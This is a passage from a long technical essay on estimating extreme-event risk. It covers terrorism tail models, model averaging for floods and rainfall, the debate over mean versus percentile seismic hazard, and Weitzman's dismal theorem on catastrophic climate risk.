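| Power law, variable start | 35% | 18% to 67% |

The intervals for the log-normal and the first power law do not overlap, yet a statistical test did not show which model fitted the data better. A reader who saw only one row would underestimate the uncertainty.

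Clauset and Woodard conclude that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier, and all four rows support that. Their range of 11% to 35% is less secure. They estimate 47.5% for international attacks alone, which make up 12% of the data and have a heavier tail. The probability of a huge attack of any kind cannot be lower than the probability of a huge international one, so this estimate contradicts the range. Pooling different kinds of attack may have hidden a heavy tail, much as pooling different kinds of rain may have done in Venezuela. When they modelled each type of weapon separately, their estimate for all attacks rose to 56%.

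For 2012 to 2021, they forecast a 19% to 46% probability of another such attack if the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year. With 400 a year the range was 4% to 12%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. The future number of attacks therefore mattered at least as much as the tail model. No attack of that size occurred, but all three models had rated that outcome more likely than not in the middle scenario, so it does little to show which model is best.

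Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that discussants of Clauset and Woodard's paper questioned how it modelled rare events and whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from one distribution. One of the discussions, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), also casts doubt on whether past trends alone can support predictions of large attacks. Clauset and Woodard agree that the process is unlikely to stay the same for long, and their method does not model attempts to prevent attacks.

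### Remedies and what they leave out

A Bayesian analyst can treat the model as another unknown, give each candidate a prior probability, and average the predictions, weighted by the posterior probabilities. This can prevent extreme overconfidence if at least one candidate has a heavy enough tail. Sisson and colleagues studied Lake Managua in Nicaragua, where Hurricane Mitch brought roughly 4,000 million cubic metres of water in 1998. Based on earlier data, the predictive return period of that volume is 343,000 years under a Gumbel distribution and 311 years under a GEV. Even if the posterior probability were 90% for the Gumbel and 10% for the GEV, the averaged prediction would imply a return period of only about 3,100 years.

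The data provide little evidence about how to weight each model. At its best fit, the GEV made the Managua data only nine times as probable as the Gumbel did, but the two plug-in return periods differed by a factor of 900. The weights depend mostly on how well each model fits ordinary years, so much of the answer can depend on the prior.

Averaging also accounts only for the models it includes. In the Student t example, an analyst might add a logistic distribution with the same standard deviation, whose 1-in-10,000 level is 8.8. Any average of the normal and the logistic gives a level between 6.4 and 8.8, but the true level is 22.2. For Venezuela, Sisson and colleagues averaged over the number of seasons. Two seasons had a posterior probability of 87% and three had 12%, and the return period stayed at about 130 years, so the result did not depend on assuming exactly two seasons. Averaging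 does not resolve the objections about thresholds and types of rain, because every model made the same assumptions about both.

Clauset and Woodard chose not to average their models' results. They warn that the usual methods can hide uncertainty about the tail and produce "spuriously precise confidence intervals". An equal average of their first three rows would be 20%, which on its own would hide that the models disagreed by a factor of almost three. Reporting the separate results next to the average would show that disagreement.

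Moins and colleagues also tried an informative prior that favours shapes near zero without fixing the shape there. A version that gave about 95% probability to shapes between −0.3 and 0.3 shortened the interval for the Garonne's 1,000-year flow by about 20%. They caution that a shorter interval does not rule out bias. If the true shape is far from zero, such a prior makes the estimate more precise but less accurate.

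Without prior knowledge, the tail can be implausibly heavy, as it was for waves in the Gulf of Mexico. For San Juan, the predictive 1,000-year daily rainfall was at least 1,400 millimetres, which hydrologists told Sisson and colleagues was physically unrealistic. The team tried cutting the GEV off at a fixed maximum, which keeps a fairly heavy tail below that point. They recommend this only when the physical limit is known, because a guessed limit brings back the problem of ruling out possible events.

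A longer record helps most when it contains a kind of event that the short record lacks. Daily rainfall data at Maiquetía began in 1961, but a flood in February 1951 had brought a reported 282 millimetres over consecutive days, and a nearby mountain station had recorded 529. Belzile and Davison take these reports as a sign that rainfall could go well beyond anything in the daily record. Such historical evidence can be more informative than another decade of years without extreme events. However, extra data cannot correct a wrong family of distributions, and the older the data, the more likely conditions are to have changed since.

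An analyst can check the tail by comparing the largest observations with the model's predictions, and by refitting the model at several thresholds to see whether the return levels stay roughly the same. The threshold test that Süveges and Davison used gave a warning about Maiquetía even without the data from December 1999. But it left two acceptable thresholds, with return periods of 600 years and 30 million years, and the earlier data didn't show which was better.

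Such checks should include the method used to compute the interval. In simulations by Belzile and Davison, intervals that extend equally far on both sides of the estimate did very badly for extreme levels. With small samples of peaks above a threshold, the true value was above the upper limit about 30% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Their refined method did much better with 60 peaks, but its intervals were about 25% wider than those from the standard likelihood method. With 20 peaks, its intervals were nearly twice as wide as the standard ones and often wider than necessary.

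## An average probability or a band of probabilities

Analysts who agree on every model can still disagree about which number to give an engineer. They can average all the models' exceedance probabilities, or report a band of probabilities and choose a point in it to design for. Earthquake specialists have argued about this choice for decades, and hydrologists have had much the same argument about floods.

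### Hazard curves and logic trees

A hazard curve shows the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength, which engineers often measure as peak ground acceleration. To compute it, an analyst needs one model of how often earthquakes of each size occur in each place, and another of how strongly each would shake the site. For a given level of shaking, she multiplies the rate of each kind of earthquake by the probability that it would exceed that level at the site, then adds the results. Simulation gives the same answer. *Objective Validation of Seismic Hazard Source Models* (Musson, 2004) describes simulating ten million years of earthquakes and sorting the yearly maxima. The level that 1,000 of these maxima exceed has a yearly exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000.

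The shape of a single curve reflects chance variation. Specialists usually have several plausible models of each kind, so they get a family of curves, whose spread reflects epistemic uncertainty. Analysts organise the models in a logic tree, which forks wherever they could reasonably make different choices (Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini, 2023, *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*). Experts give each branch a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to one. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight of one complete model, which has its own hazard curve.

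Suppose three models give these yearly probabilities for one level of shaking:

| Weight | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

The weighted mean is 0.000163, or about 1 in 6,100, and about 60% of it comes from the model with a 10% weight. The median is 1 in 10,000 and the 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000. Repeating the calculation at every level of shaking gives a mean curve and a set of percentile curves. The mean curve is the predictive answer, with expert weights instead of posterior probabilities, and the percentile curves form a credible band.

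### How far the mean is above the median

With many models, the logarithm of the exceedance probability often has a roughly normal distribution. If its standard deviation is β and the median probability is M, the exceedance probability is M·e^(βZ), where Z is a standard normal variable. Let φ be the density of Z. Since e^(βz)φ(z) = e^(β²/2)φ(z − β), the average of e^(βZ) is

∫ e^(βz) φ(z) dz = e^(β²/2) ∫ φ(z − β) dz = e^(β²/2)

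The mean is therefore e^(β²/2) times the median. The exceedance probability equals this mean when Z = β/2, so the mean is at percentile Φ(β/2).

| β | Mean ÷ median | Percentile of the mean | 84th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 60th | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 69th | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 84th | 7.3 |
| 3 | 90 | 93rd | 20 |
| 3.5 | 460 | 96th | 32 |

When β is above about 3.3, the mean is above the 95th percentile, much as the predictive probability of the insurer's largest losses was above its credible interval.

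The formula also shows how much the mean depends on the most pessimistic models. Half of the mean comes from values of Z above β, so when β is 2, half comes from the most pessimistic 2.3% of the distribution. A small change in the weight of those models can change the mean a great deal while barely changing the median.

Kwong and Jaiswal (2023), in *Uses of epistemic uncertainties in the USGS National Seismic Hazard Models*, found that a log-normal distribution was a reasonable approximation in most of the cases they examined in California and Hawaii. It cannot be exactly right, because it allows probabilities above one.

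### Mean and median at real sites

The difference between mean and median became a practical problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the Electric Power Research Institute and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory both estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their median curves for the same site were broadly similar, but Livermore's mean curves were much higher because its experts had expressed more uncertainty. In response, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) wrote guidelines in 1997 for eliciting and combining expert judgements.

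Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026) recount this history in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* and compare thirty site studies, all but one for nuclear facilities. They divided the shaking on the mean curve by the shaking on the median curve for return periods from 475 to 100,000 years. Most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5, and many were close to 1.2.

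These are ratios of shaking, and the corresponding ratios of probability are larger. If the exceedance probability falls as shaking to the power −k, a ratio of R in shaking corresponds to a ratio of R^k in probability. In these studies, k was between 1.5 and 3.5. With R = 1.2 and k = 2.5, the mean probability is about 1.6 times the median, which is close to the β = 1 row of the table. With R = 1.5 and k = 3.5, the mean is 4.1 times the median and, if the distribution is log-normal, at about the 80th percentile.

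Aldama-Bustos and Douglas note that the mean curve is often close to the median at short return periods but can reach about the 84th percentile at long ones. The band's width, measured in shaking, stayed roughly constant, although they had expected it to widen at long return periods.

The log-normal formula can explain both observations. A standard deviation of σ in the logarithm of shaking becomes β = kσ in the logarithm of probability, where k is the steepness of the hazard curve, which usually increases at rarer levels. Most of the thirty studies had σ between 0.3 and 0.6. At σ = 0.45, raising k from 1.5 to 3.5 moves the mean from the 63rd to the 78th percentile, although the band of shaking values stays equally wide.

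Livermore's 1994 study of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the most uncertain, with a σ for peak ground acceleration of about 0.9 at 10,000 years. With k = 2.5, that σ would make the mean probability about 13 times the median. A 2014 study of the same site had a more typical spread.

Later studies of a site usually had narrower bands than earlier ones, but at Yucca Mountain in Nevada the band widened. A preliminary study had a σ of about 0.2 for one measure of shaking, and the full study had about 0.5, probably because it represented the uncertainty more completely. A narrow band can therefore mean either that the analysts know a lot about a site or that they left out some of the uncertainty.

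### The argument for the mean

*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (McGuire, Cornell and Toro, 2005) concludes that the mean is always preferable to a percentile when a decision needs a single representation of the hazard. It argues that the mean is consistent with modern interpretations of probability and with precedents in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

The first reason relies on treating probability as a degree of belief. An engineer's probability of strong shaking next year should then reflect her doubts about the models as well as chance variation, and averaging over the models accounts for both.

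Cost-benefit analysis uses the mean probability of failure. If a failure costs C and has a yearly probability of p, the expected yearly loss is pC. Averaging over the models gives C times the mean of p, however wide the band is. No percentile can replace the mean in this calculation, which requires the expected loss to be finite. Safety goals that limit the expected number of failures also depend on the mean. If a regulator wants to expect at most one failure a year across 10,000 similar plants, the mean yearly probability per plant must be 1 in 10,000 or less.

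People who agree to use an average must still decide what to average. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, suggest that, given current design practice, it may be more rational to fix the return period and average the shaking across models than to fix the shaking and average the probabilities. The first option corresponds to the posterior mean of a return level, and the second to the predictive return level. With σ = 0.45 and k = 2.5, averaging the shaking gives a 10,000-year level 11% above the median, while the mean hazard curve gives a level 29% above the median. The lower level has a return period of only about 6,800 years on the mean curve, so it would not satisfy a regulator who had limited the expected number of failures.

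### The argument for percentiles

Other specialists describe the hazard with percentiles. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, cites Abrahamson and Bommer (2005) for this approach and notes that analysts usually choose the 85th or 90th percentile. Designing for a high percentile provides a margin in case the more pessimistic models are right. *Epistemic and Non-epistemic Values in Earthquake Engineering* uses the choice between the mean and a percentile to illustrate how practical as well as scientific aims influence hazard estimates.

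Percentiles are also more stable than the mean. In the example with three models, if the experts change the weight of the most pessimistic model from 10% to 5% or 20% and adjust the middle model's weight to compensate, the mean becomes 1 in 8,500 or 1 in 4,000, but the median stays at 1 in 10,000. Specialists who distrust the weights of extreme models may see this as an advantage. However, the median would also stay the same if the most pessimistic model gave a probability of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, and an engineer would want to know about that difference.

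A fixed percentile also gives uneven protection. Suppose a regulator requires every plant to have an 84th-percentile failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Where β is 1, the mean failure probability is about 1 in 16,000, but where β is 3, it is about 1 in 2,200. The plants with the most uncertain hazard would therefore fail most often on average, even though all the plants met the same rule.

A US National Research Council panel raised a different objection in *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of its 1997 review of the SSHAC guidelines. The panel argued that percentile curves depend on how much detail analysts put into their models, while the mean curve barely does.

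Suppose a region has one damaging earthquake every 1,000 years on average, and an earthquake in a tenth of the region would be close enough to threaten a plant. One analyst assumes that each earthquake strikes at a random place, so she gets a yearly probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 for the plant, with no band. Another analyst thinks that every earthquake comes from the same undiscovered fault, which has a 10% chance of being near the plant. He gets a 10% chance that the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is zero. Both analysts get a mean of 1 in 10,000, but his median is zero and his 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000.

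The panel calls the choice of how much epistemic uncertainty to include in such models "essentially arbitrary", and concludes that any decision based on percentiles is therefore arbitrary too. That seems right for the first earthquake, to which the two analysts give the same probability. But his band reflects a real disagreement about what they would learn from that earthquake. If it strikes near the plant, she will leave her estimate at 1 in 10,000 and he will raise his to 1 in 1,000.

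The panel instead suggests asking each expert for a mean curve and showing how much the curves differ. Each curve averages over that expert's own uncertainty, so it does not depend on which kind of model the expert prefers. A decision-maker could then see whether relying on a different expert would change the decision.

### Two readings of expert weights

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, trace the dispute to two "irreconcilable" ways of interpreting a logic tree. One group of specialists, including McGuire and Musson, regards the mean hazard as the hazard and gives percentiles no probabilistic meaning. The other uses the full range of results to show where the true long-run frequency of strong shaking might be.

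Marzocchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two boys who own biased coins. Tim has two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.4 and 0.3, and Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks a boy at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, the long-run frequency of heads is 0.54, the weighted mean. But if the same unknown boy tosses the same unknown coin every time, the long-run frequency is 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8. They argue that earthquake hazard resembles the second case, because a site has only one true frequency of strong shaking, so the mean alone does not describe the hazard.

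In this example, the difference matters only when there is more than one toss. For a single toss, the probability of heads is 0.54 in both cases. For ten tosses, the probability that all of them are heads is 0.2% if someone picks a new coin each time, but 2.7% if the same coin is used throughout. The same was true of trials that share one failure rate.

The difference also affects how scientists should test hazard models. Suppose the unknown coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. Someone who tests only the mean would reject the model, because 70 heads is more than three standard deviations above the 54 expected from a coin with a probability of 0.54. Yet the model included a coin with a probability of 0.7 among the possibilities. Marzocchi and colleagues warn that testing only the mean hazard can lead scientists to reject reliable models in the same way. They propose treating the logic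 tree's results as a sample from a wider distribution of expert opinion, and testing that distribution against observations.

De Finetti would have objected to calling the band a range for an unknown probability. He regarded a probability as one person's degree of belief, so in his view there is no true probability for that person to be uncertain about. But his own theorem shows that if someone considers a long series of yes-or-no events exchangeable, her probabilities must be the same as if the series had an unknown long-run frequency and she had a probability distribution for it. The band then describes her beliefs about that frequency, which people could in principle observe. Her probability for the next event is the mean of the distribution.

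The SSHAC report cites de Finetti for the view that all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and uses his theorem to justify separating chance from ignorance. The National Academies panel replies that the theorem explains how to combine the two, but not how to separate them in practice or how to make a decision. It also points out that a rational person should offer the same bet on a coin just before the toss, when the uncertainty is due to chance, as just after it has landed unseen, when the uncertainty is due to ignorance.

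### Whether the weights are probabilities

Averaging over models is a valid use of probability theory only if exactly one of the models is right, and few specialists believe that any of their models is right. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, answers that a model's weight is the probability that it is the best of those under consideration. Exactly one model must be the best, so the weights can still be probabilities. According to *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards*, Marzocchi and Jordan have made a similar defence.

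This makes the weights consistent, but the average can still be inaccurate. To calculate the probability of strong shaking, an analyst needs to know how likely strong shaking is if a particular model is the best one, which may differ from the probability that the model gives. If every model leaves out the same active fault, even the best one will give a probability that is too low. *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* therefore recommends interpreting hazard estimates as conditional on what the analysts know. Percentile curves have the same limitation, because they come from the same models.

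Zanetti questions whether experts can give precise weights at all. Historical records of strong earthquakes often cover only a few centuries, while a full test of the models would take thousands of years. He considers three defences of precise weights:

- **The weights describe the experts' own uncertainty, so they can be precise even when data are scarce.** Zanetti replies that the question is whether the evidence justifies such precision. He quotes Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, who ask why someone who struggles to give a precise probability for an event would find it easier to give precise weights to different probabilities.
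- **Experts give vague judgements, and analysts turn them into numbers.** This conversion is partly arbitrary, and it can make the final hazard too high or too low.
- **Analysts have to report uncertainty that they cannot reduce.** Zanetti agrees, but thinks they can do so with ranges of probabilities instead of precise weights.

He recommends a method developed by Brian Hill and Richard Bradley, in which experts give a set of nested ranges. They might have low confidence that a yearly probability is exactly 1%, and high confidence that it is no more than 5%. Decisions with higher stakes require more confidence, so a nuclear regulator would use a wider range than someone designing a shed. The experts judge the final probability directly instead of weighting the parts of a model, because they may not foresee the combined effect of those parts.

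Zanetti applies the method to the 2019 Italian hazard model, which combines 11 models of how often earthquakes occur. Their weighted average is about 5.7 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 a year in the Italian region. The two models that the experts rated highest have nearly equal weights and give about 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti argues that experts who trust both should be confident that the frequency is close to one of these figures, and much less confident in a value halfway between them, such as 5.4.

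A mean of 5.4 is the expected number of earthquakes next year if the two models are equally likely, and someone can use it without believing that it is the true frequency. An insurer that paid a fixed sum for each earthquake would base its premium on 5.4, even if it were sure that the long-run frequency was something else.

Zanetti's stronger argument is that small, arbitrary differences in weights can change the result, as they did in the example with three models. Nested ranges make the vagueness in the weights visible, but an engineer still has to choose one design. She could use the highest probability in the range that suits the stakes, but someone would first have to decide how much confidence a nuclear plant requires. That decision could be as arbitrary as turning an expert's "fairly likely" into 0.7.

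### Expected probability in flood estimates

Hydrologists have had a similar dispute about whether to adjust flood levels for "expected probability", which is the chance that a flood exceeds an estimated level, averaged over repeated records. Leo Beard proposed an adjustment in 1960, and Jery Stedinger revisited the question in 1983. Bulletin 17B, the US government's 1982 guide to flood frequency, described how to make the adjustment but left its use as a policy decision.

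The dispute is easiest to follow with exponential data. Suppose a hydrologist has ten yearly flood peaks from an exponential distribution with an unknown mean, like the insurer's ten losses. If a town builds a wall to her plug-in 100-year level, floods will exceed it in 2.3% of years on average, instead of the intended 1%. Building to the predictive level corrects this.

Suppose she instead estimates the yearly probability of flooding for a house that stands exactly at the true 100-year level. Over repeated records of ten peaks, her plug-in estimate averages 1.5%, already above the true 1%, and the predictive probability averages 2.7%. The adjustment that corrects the wall's failure rate therefore makes the average estimate for the house worse. An agency that adds up expected flood damage for thousands of existing houses could overstate it considerably.

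The two results differ because the height of the wall depends on the record. When the record contains unusually small floods, the town builds a low wall, and the adjustment compensates for the high risk of overtopping in those cases. The height of the house doesn't depend on the record, so there is nothing similar to compensate for.

A Bayesian would reply that the homeowner has only one record and does not know that the house is at the 100-year level, so the predictive probability given that record and the prior is right for both the wall and the house. But an agency that cares about its average error across many sites has reason to check how its method performs for houses as well as for walls.

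### What the band adds

The mean is enough to calculate the expected loss from a decision that the owner makes once and never revisits. The band also matters if she might learn more before deciding. Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion, the plant will operate for 50 years, and $6 million of strengthening would remove the risk entirely. With the three models from the first example, and ignoring discounting, the expected loss without strengthening is $0.5 million, $5 million or $50 million. The weighted average is about $8.2 million, so an owner who has to decide now should strengthen the plant.

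If a study could show which model was right, she would need to strengthen the plant only if it was the pessimistic one, which has a 10% chance of being right. Her expected cost would fall from $6 million to $3.75 million, so the study would be worth up to $2.25 million. If all three models had given the mean probability of 1 in 6,100, the study would have been worth nothing. Because the mean is the same in both cases, she needs the band to tell whether the study is worth paying for.

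New evidence can also arrive after construction. The National Academies panel cites Veneziano (1995), which found that decisions should depend only on the mean if it will stay constant during a project's lifetime, and should otherwise account for possible changes. In the panel's example, retrofitting a finished plant is expensive if the estimated hazard rises, while a fall in the estimate brings only a modest gain.

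For example, suppose the mean hazard at a plant site is 80% of the legal limit. A study due in ten years has a 20% chance of raising it to twice the limit and an 80% chance of lowering it to half the limit, so today's mean is still 80%. If extra strength costs $10 million now and a retrofit would cost $100 million, the expected cost of waiting is $20 million, so the owner should pay for the extra strength now. If no study were due, she could safely build the cheaper design. The decision depends on how much of the uncertainty people are likely to resolve during the plant's lifetime, but a band shows only the total uncertainty.

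The band also helps when many sites share the same error. Suppose a government has 1,000 structures, each with a mean failure probability of 1 in 1,000 a year and β = 1, and replaces any that fail. It should expect ten failures over ten years. If the errors in the estimates are independent from site to site, the probability of more than 20 failures is about 0.2%. If all the estimates come from one model and share the same error, that probability is about 12%, so the government needs a much larger emergency fund.

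To work this out, it would need to know how errors at different sites are related, and a separate band for each site does not show that. A similar problem arises at a single site. Kwong and Jaiswal found that the correlation between the errors at two levels of shaking varies with the location and the measure of shaking. An engineer calculating a building's mean failure probability can ignore this correlation, because she only has to add up mean probabilities. To calculate a credible interval for the failure probability, she needs to know whether the hazard curve is likely to be too low at both moderate and severe shaking. The percentile curves alone do not show this, so she has to go back to the individual models.

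## When averaging makes the expected loss infinite

The case for using the mean hazard assumes that the expected loss is finite. It can be infinite even when every candidate model has a finite mean, because averaging over uncertain parameters can make the predictive tail too heavy.

### One past loss instead of ten

Suppose the insurer with exponential losses has only one past loss, s = $1 million. With the prior 1/λ, the posterior density of λ is se^(−sλ), and the predictive exceedance probability is

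P(Y > x | data) = 1/(1 + x/s)

The mean of a nonnegative quantity is the area under its exceedance curve. For the predictive distribution, the area up to a level c is s·ln(1 + c/s), which grows without limit as c rises. The predictive mean is therefore infinite, although the mean loss 1/λ is finite for every possible λ. This happens because the posterior density does not vanish near λ = 0, where 1/λ is huge.

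The predictive median is still $1 million, and the 95% predictive interval runs from about $26,000 to $39 million. The insurer can also price a policy that limits its payout. The expected payout on the next loss is $6.9 million with a limit of $1 billion and $13.8 million with a limit of $1 trillion, so raising the limit a thousandfold only doubles the expected payout.

The predictive mean is finite when there are at least two losses. If n losses add up to S, it is S/(n − 1), which is $1.11 million for the insurer with ten losses.

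If the insurer kept collecting losses, their average would settle at the true value of 1/λ. It would not settle if the losses themselves came from a distribution with an infinite mean. Chen and Wang (2024) discuss such models for catastrophic losses in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* and warn that many results that hold for finite means fail or even reverse.

### When the shape is uncertain

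Under a generalised Pareto distribution, the mean excess over the threshold is σᵤ/(1 − ξ) if the shape ξ is below 1 and infinite otherwise. If the posterior puts any probability on shapes of 1 or more, the predictive mean is infinite. For the Gulf of Mexico waves, the posterior based on 16 peaks put 5% probability on shapes above 1, so the expected height of the next peak was infinite. Excluding shapes of 1 and above may not be enough, because the average of 1/(1 − ξ) is still infinite if the posterior density does not fall to zero as ξ approaches 1.

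More data do not solve this problem if the prior is flat over all shapes, because any finite record leaves some posterior probability, however small, on shapes above 1. The flat prior on the shape that Jewson and colleagues found most reliable for the GEV would also give an infinite mean if it extended above 1. The resulting return levels could still be exceeded at almost the right frequency, because a return level depends on the distribution only up to a certain probability, while the mean depends on the whole distribution.

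*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the total moral value of the distant future. In one of its models, life spreads into isolated clusters that multiply or die out independently. Both the good and bad tails of the total are so heavy in this model that its expected value is undefined. Giving the model any positive probability makes the overall expected value undefined, whatever the other models predict.

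### Geweke's result on growth and risk aversion

Economists often measure outcomes by utility instead of money, because losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. A common choice is constant relative risk aversion:

U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1 − η)

Here C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, utility is −1/C, which falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero.

Suppose the log of next year's consumption C is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If both are known, expected utility for η = 2 is −e^(−μ + σ²/2), which is finite. If σ is unknown, the analyst must average e^(σ²/2) over the posterior of σ. With the usual neutral prior, the posterior density falls only as a power of σ, so the average is infinite and expected utility is minus infinity. Equivalently, the predictive distribution of log C is a Student t, whose tail falls too slowly to offset the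 exponential growth of 1/C as log C falls.

John Geweke published this result in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), which concludes that the existence of expected utility is "fragile" under changes in distributions and prior information.

The expected loss is infinite because of what happens at extremely low consumption. Suppose an economist has 50 yearly growth rates with a standard deviation of 2%. As consumption falls, the predictive density times 1/C shrinks until log consumption is about 50 below its average, then starts to grow. For someone who normally spends $50,000 a year, that point corresponds to yearly consumption of about 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. If the economist stopped the calculation at one dollar, the tail would make no visible difference to the expected loss.

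### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change is a case where the tail does matter. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people should give up today for one extra, certain unit of consumption in about two centuries. With today's consumption set to 1, the answer is

M = β·E[U′(C)]/U′(1)

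where β discounts future utility and U′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption. For constant relative risk aversion, U′(C) = C^(−η). His "dismal theorem" has these premises:

1. Society judges policies by expected utility.
2. Relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.
3. The logarithm of future consumption, after climate damage, has a known mean and an unknown spread s. The distribution may have any of a wide range of forms, including ones with thin tails or a limited range when s is known.
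4. The prior for s is proportional to s^(−k), for some number k.
5. The evidence is equivalent to a finite number n of independent observations.
6. Nothing sets a positive lower limit on consumption.

Under these premises M is infinite. For large s, the posterior density falls like a power of s, while the marginal utility of a bad outcome grows exponentially with s, so their product eventually grows without bound, however large n and k are. Weitzman credits Michael Schwarz with the general result about the power-law tail and Geweke with the first example of the infinite expectation.

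Weitzman compares s to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. From 22 studies cited by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2007, he estimated a 5% probability that it exceeds 7 °C and a 1% probability that it exceeds 10 °C. A rough allowance for carbon released by warming soils and seabeds raised these thresholds to 10 °C and 20 °C. He calls the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

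Weitzman does not think society should pay an infinite price. He replaces the sixth premise with a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and derives this minimum from the value society places on avoiding its own end. Let V be the rate at which people would give up consumption to reduce the probability of that catastrophe, as a multiple of current consumption. For η = 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + V) of current consumption, and the largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is qV/(1 + qV).

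| V | Minimum consumption | Payment if q = 0.05% | Payment if q = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 33% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 83% | 98% |

A value of 100 is typical of estimates for an individual life. Weitzman thinks the figure for civilisation is much higher, but nobody knows how much higher. The payment depends on the product of q and V, both of which are very uncertain.

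### An infinite price for the first unit

One objection is that M is the price of only a very small transfer to the future. Suppose future consumption will equal today's, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will be zero. With η = 2 and no discounting, the first tiny amount people save is infinitely valuable, because it might be all that anyone has. But once people have saved something, future consumption can no longer be zero. The best amount to save is 6.3% of today's consumption, or about 0.6% if the chance of zero is one in a million.

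In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) attributes this objection to Horowitz and Lange and to Karp. He replies that the objection requires a way to deliver consumption to the future with certainty. Cutting emissions only makes disasters less likely, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long.

Millner therefore lets spending change the tail of the temperature distribution. Suppose that, at high temperatures T, consumption falls like T^(−γ) and the probability density of warming falls like T^(−g). Utility then changes like −T^(γ(η−1)), and its expected value is finite only if

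g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

One simple climate model gives g = 2. With γ = 2, as in a widely used economic model, η must then be below 1.5 for the expected loss to be finite. With Weitzman's steeper damage estimate, γ = 6.7, η must be below 1.15. If η is above the limit, only policies that make the tail thinner are useful, and such policies may not exist.

William Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policy. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that if nothing could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, then however bad they were, they would not affect the choice between policies.

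### Limits on warming and on losses

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. For example, a physical limit on warming would rule out extreme values of s. Nordhaus later used ice-core records covering 400,000 years to derive an upper bound of about 11 °C for climate sensitivity, and suggested cutting off its distribution at around 12 °C.

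Millner adds that high climate sensitivity takes a long time to have its full effect. In a simple model, warming t years after carbon dioxide doubles is S[1 − exp(−K√t/S)], where S is climate sensitivity and K is a constant. However large S is, warming by year t cannot exceed K√t.

But a limit on temperature does not limit the damage. Millner notes that the usual damage formulas leave some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption falls to zero at a temperature the world could reach, expected utility is minus infinity for any η of 1 or more, regardless of the shape of the temperature distribution's tail.

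Nordhaus also examined past economic collapses. He used ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of at least 15% had a Pareto tail with an exponent of 4.2, and declines of more than 70% had an exponent of 2.4. If the probability that consumption falls below a fraction c of its starting level is proportional to c^a, expected marginal utility is finite when η is below a. (Nordhaus puts the limit at a + 1, but that applies to the exponent of the density, and he appears to have estimated the exponent of the cumulative probability.)

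With η = 2, expected marginal utility is finite under both estimates of the exponent, but the second estimate has a standard error of at least 0.75. If we treat that error as normal, there is a roughly 30% probability that the exponent is below 2. Averaging over the exponent would then make expected marginal utility infinite again, just as uncertainty about ξ does for the generalised Pareto. The data also describe countries that could trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

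### Limits on utility

Many critics instead reject the second premise. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero and that society could deflect for $10 trillion. With η above 1, the utility function implies that society should pay even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Few people would agree, which suggests that the function does not describe their preferences near zero consumption.

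Pindyck argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that unbounded marginal utility makes little sense. If marginal utility is bounded, its expected value is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. For example, in the earlier pair of distributions with the same 95% interval, the probability of a value below −1 is 16% under the normal and about 10% under the Student t. If every outcome below −1 is about equally bad, the risk is greater under the normal.

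Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that a bound only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the analyst sets it. Millner answers with a smooth alternative to a bound. For η above 1, utility is proportional to −(ν + C/η)^(1−η), and the constant ν keeps utility finite at zero consumption. For η = 4 and a very heavy-tailed distribution of growth, M falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes as ν rises further.

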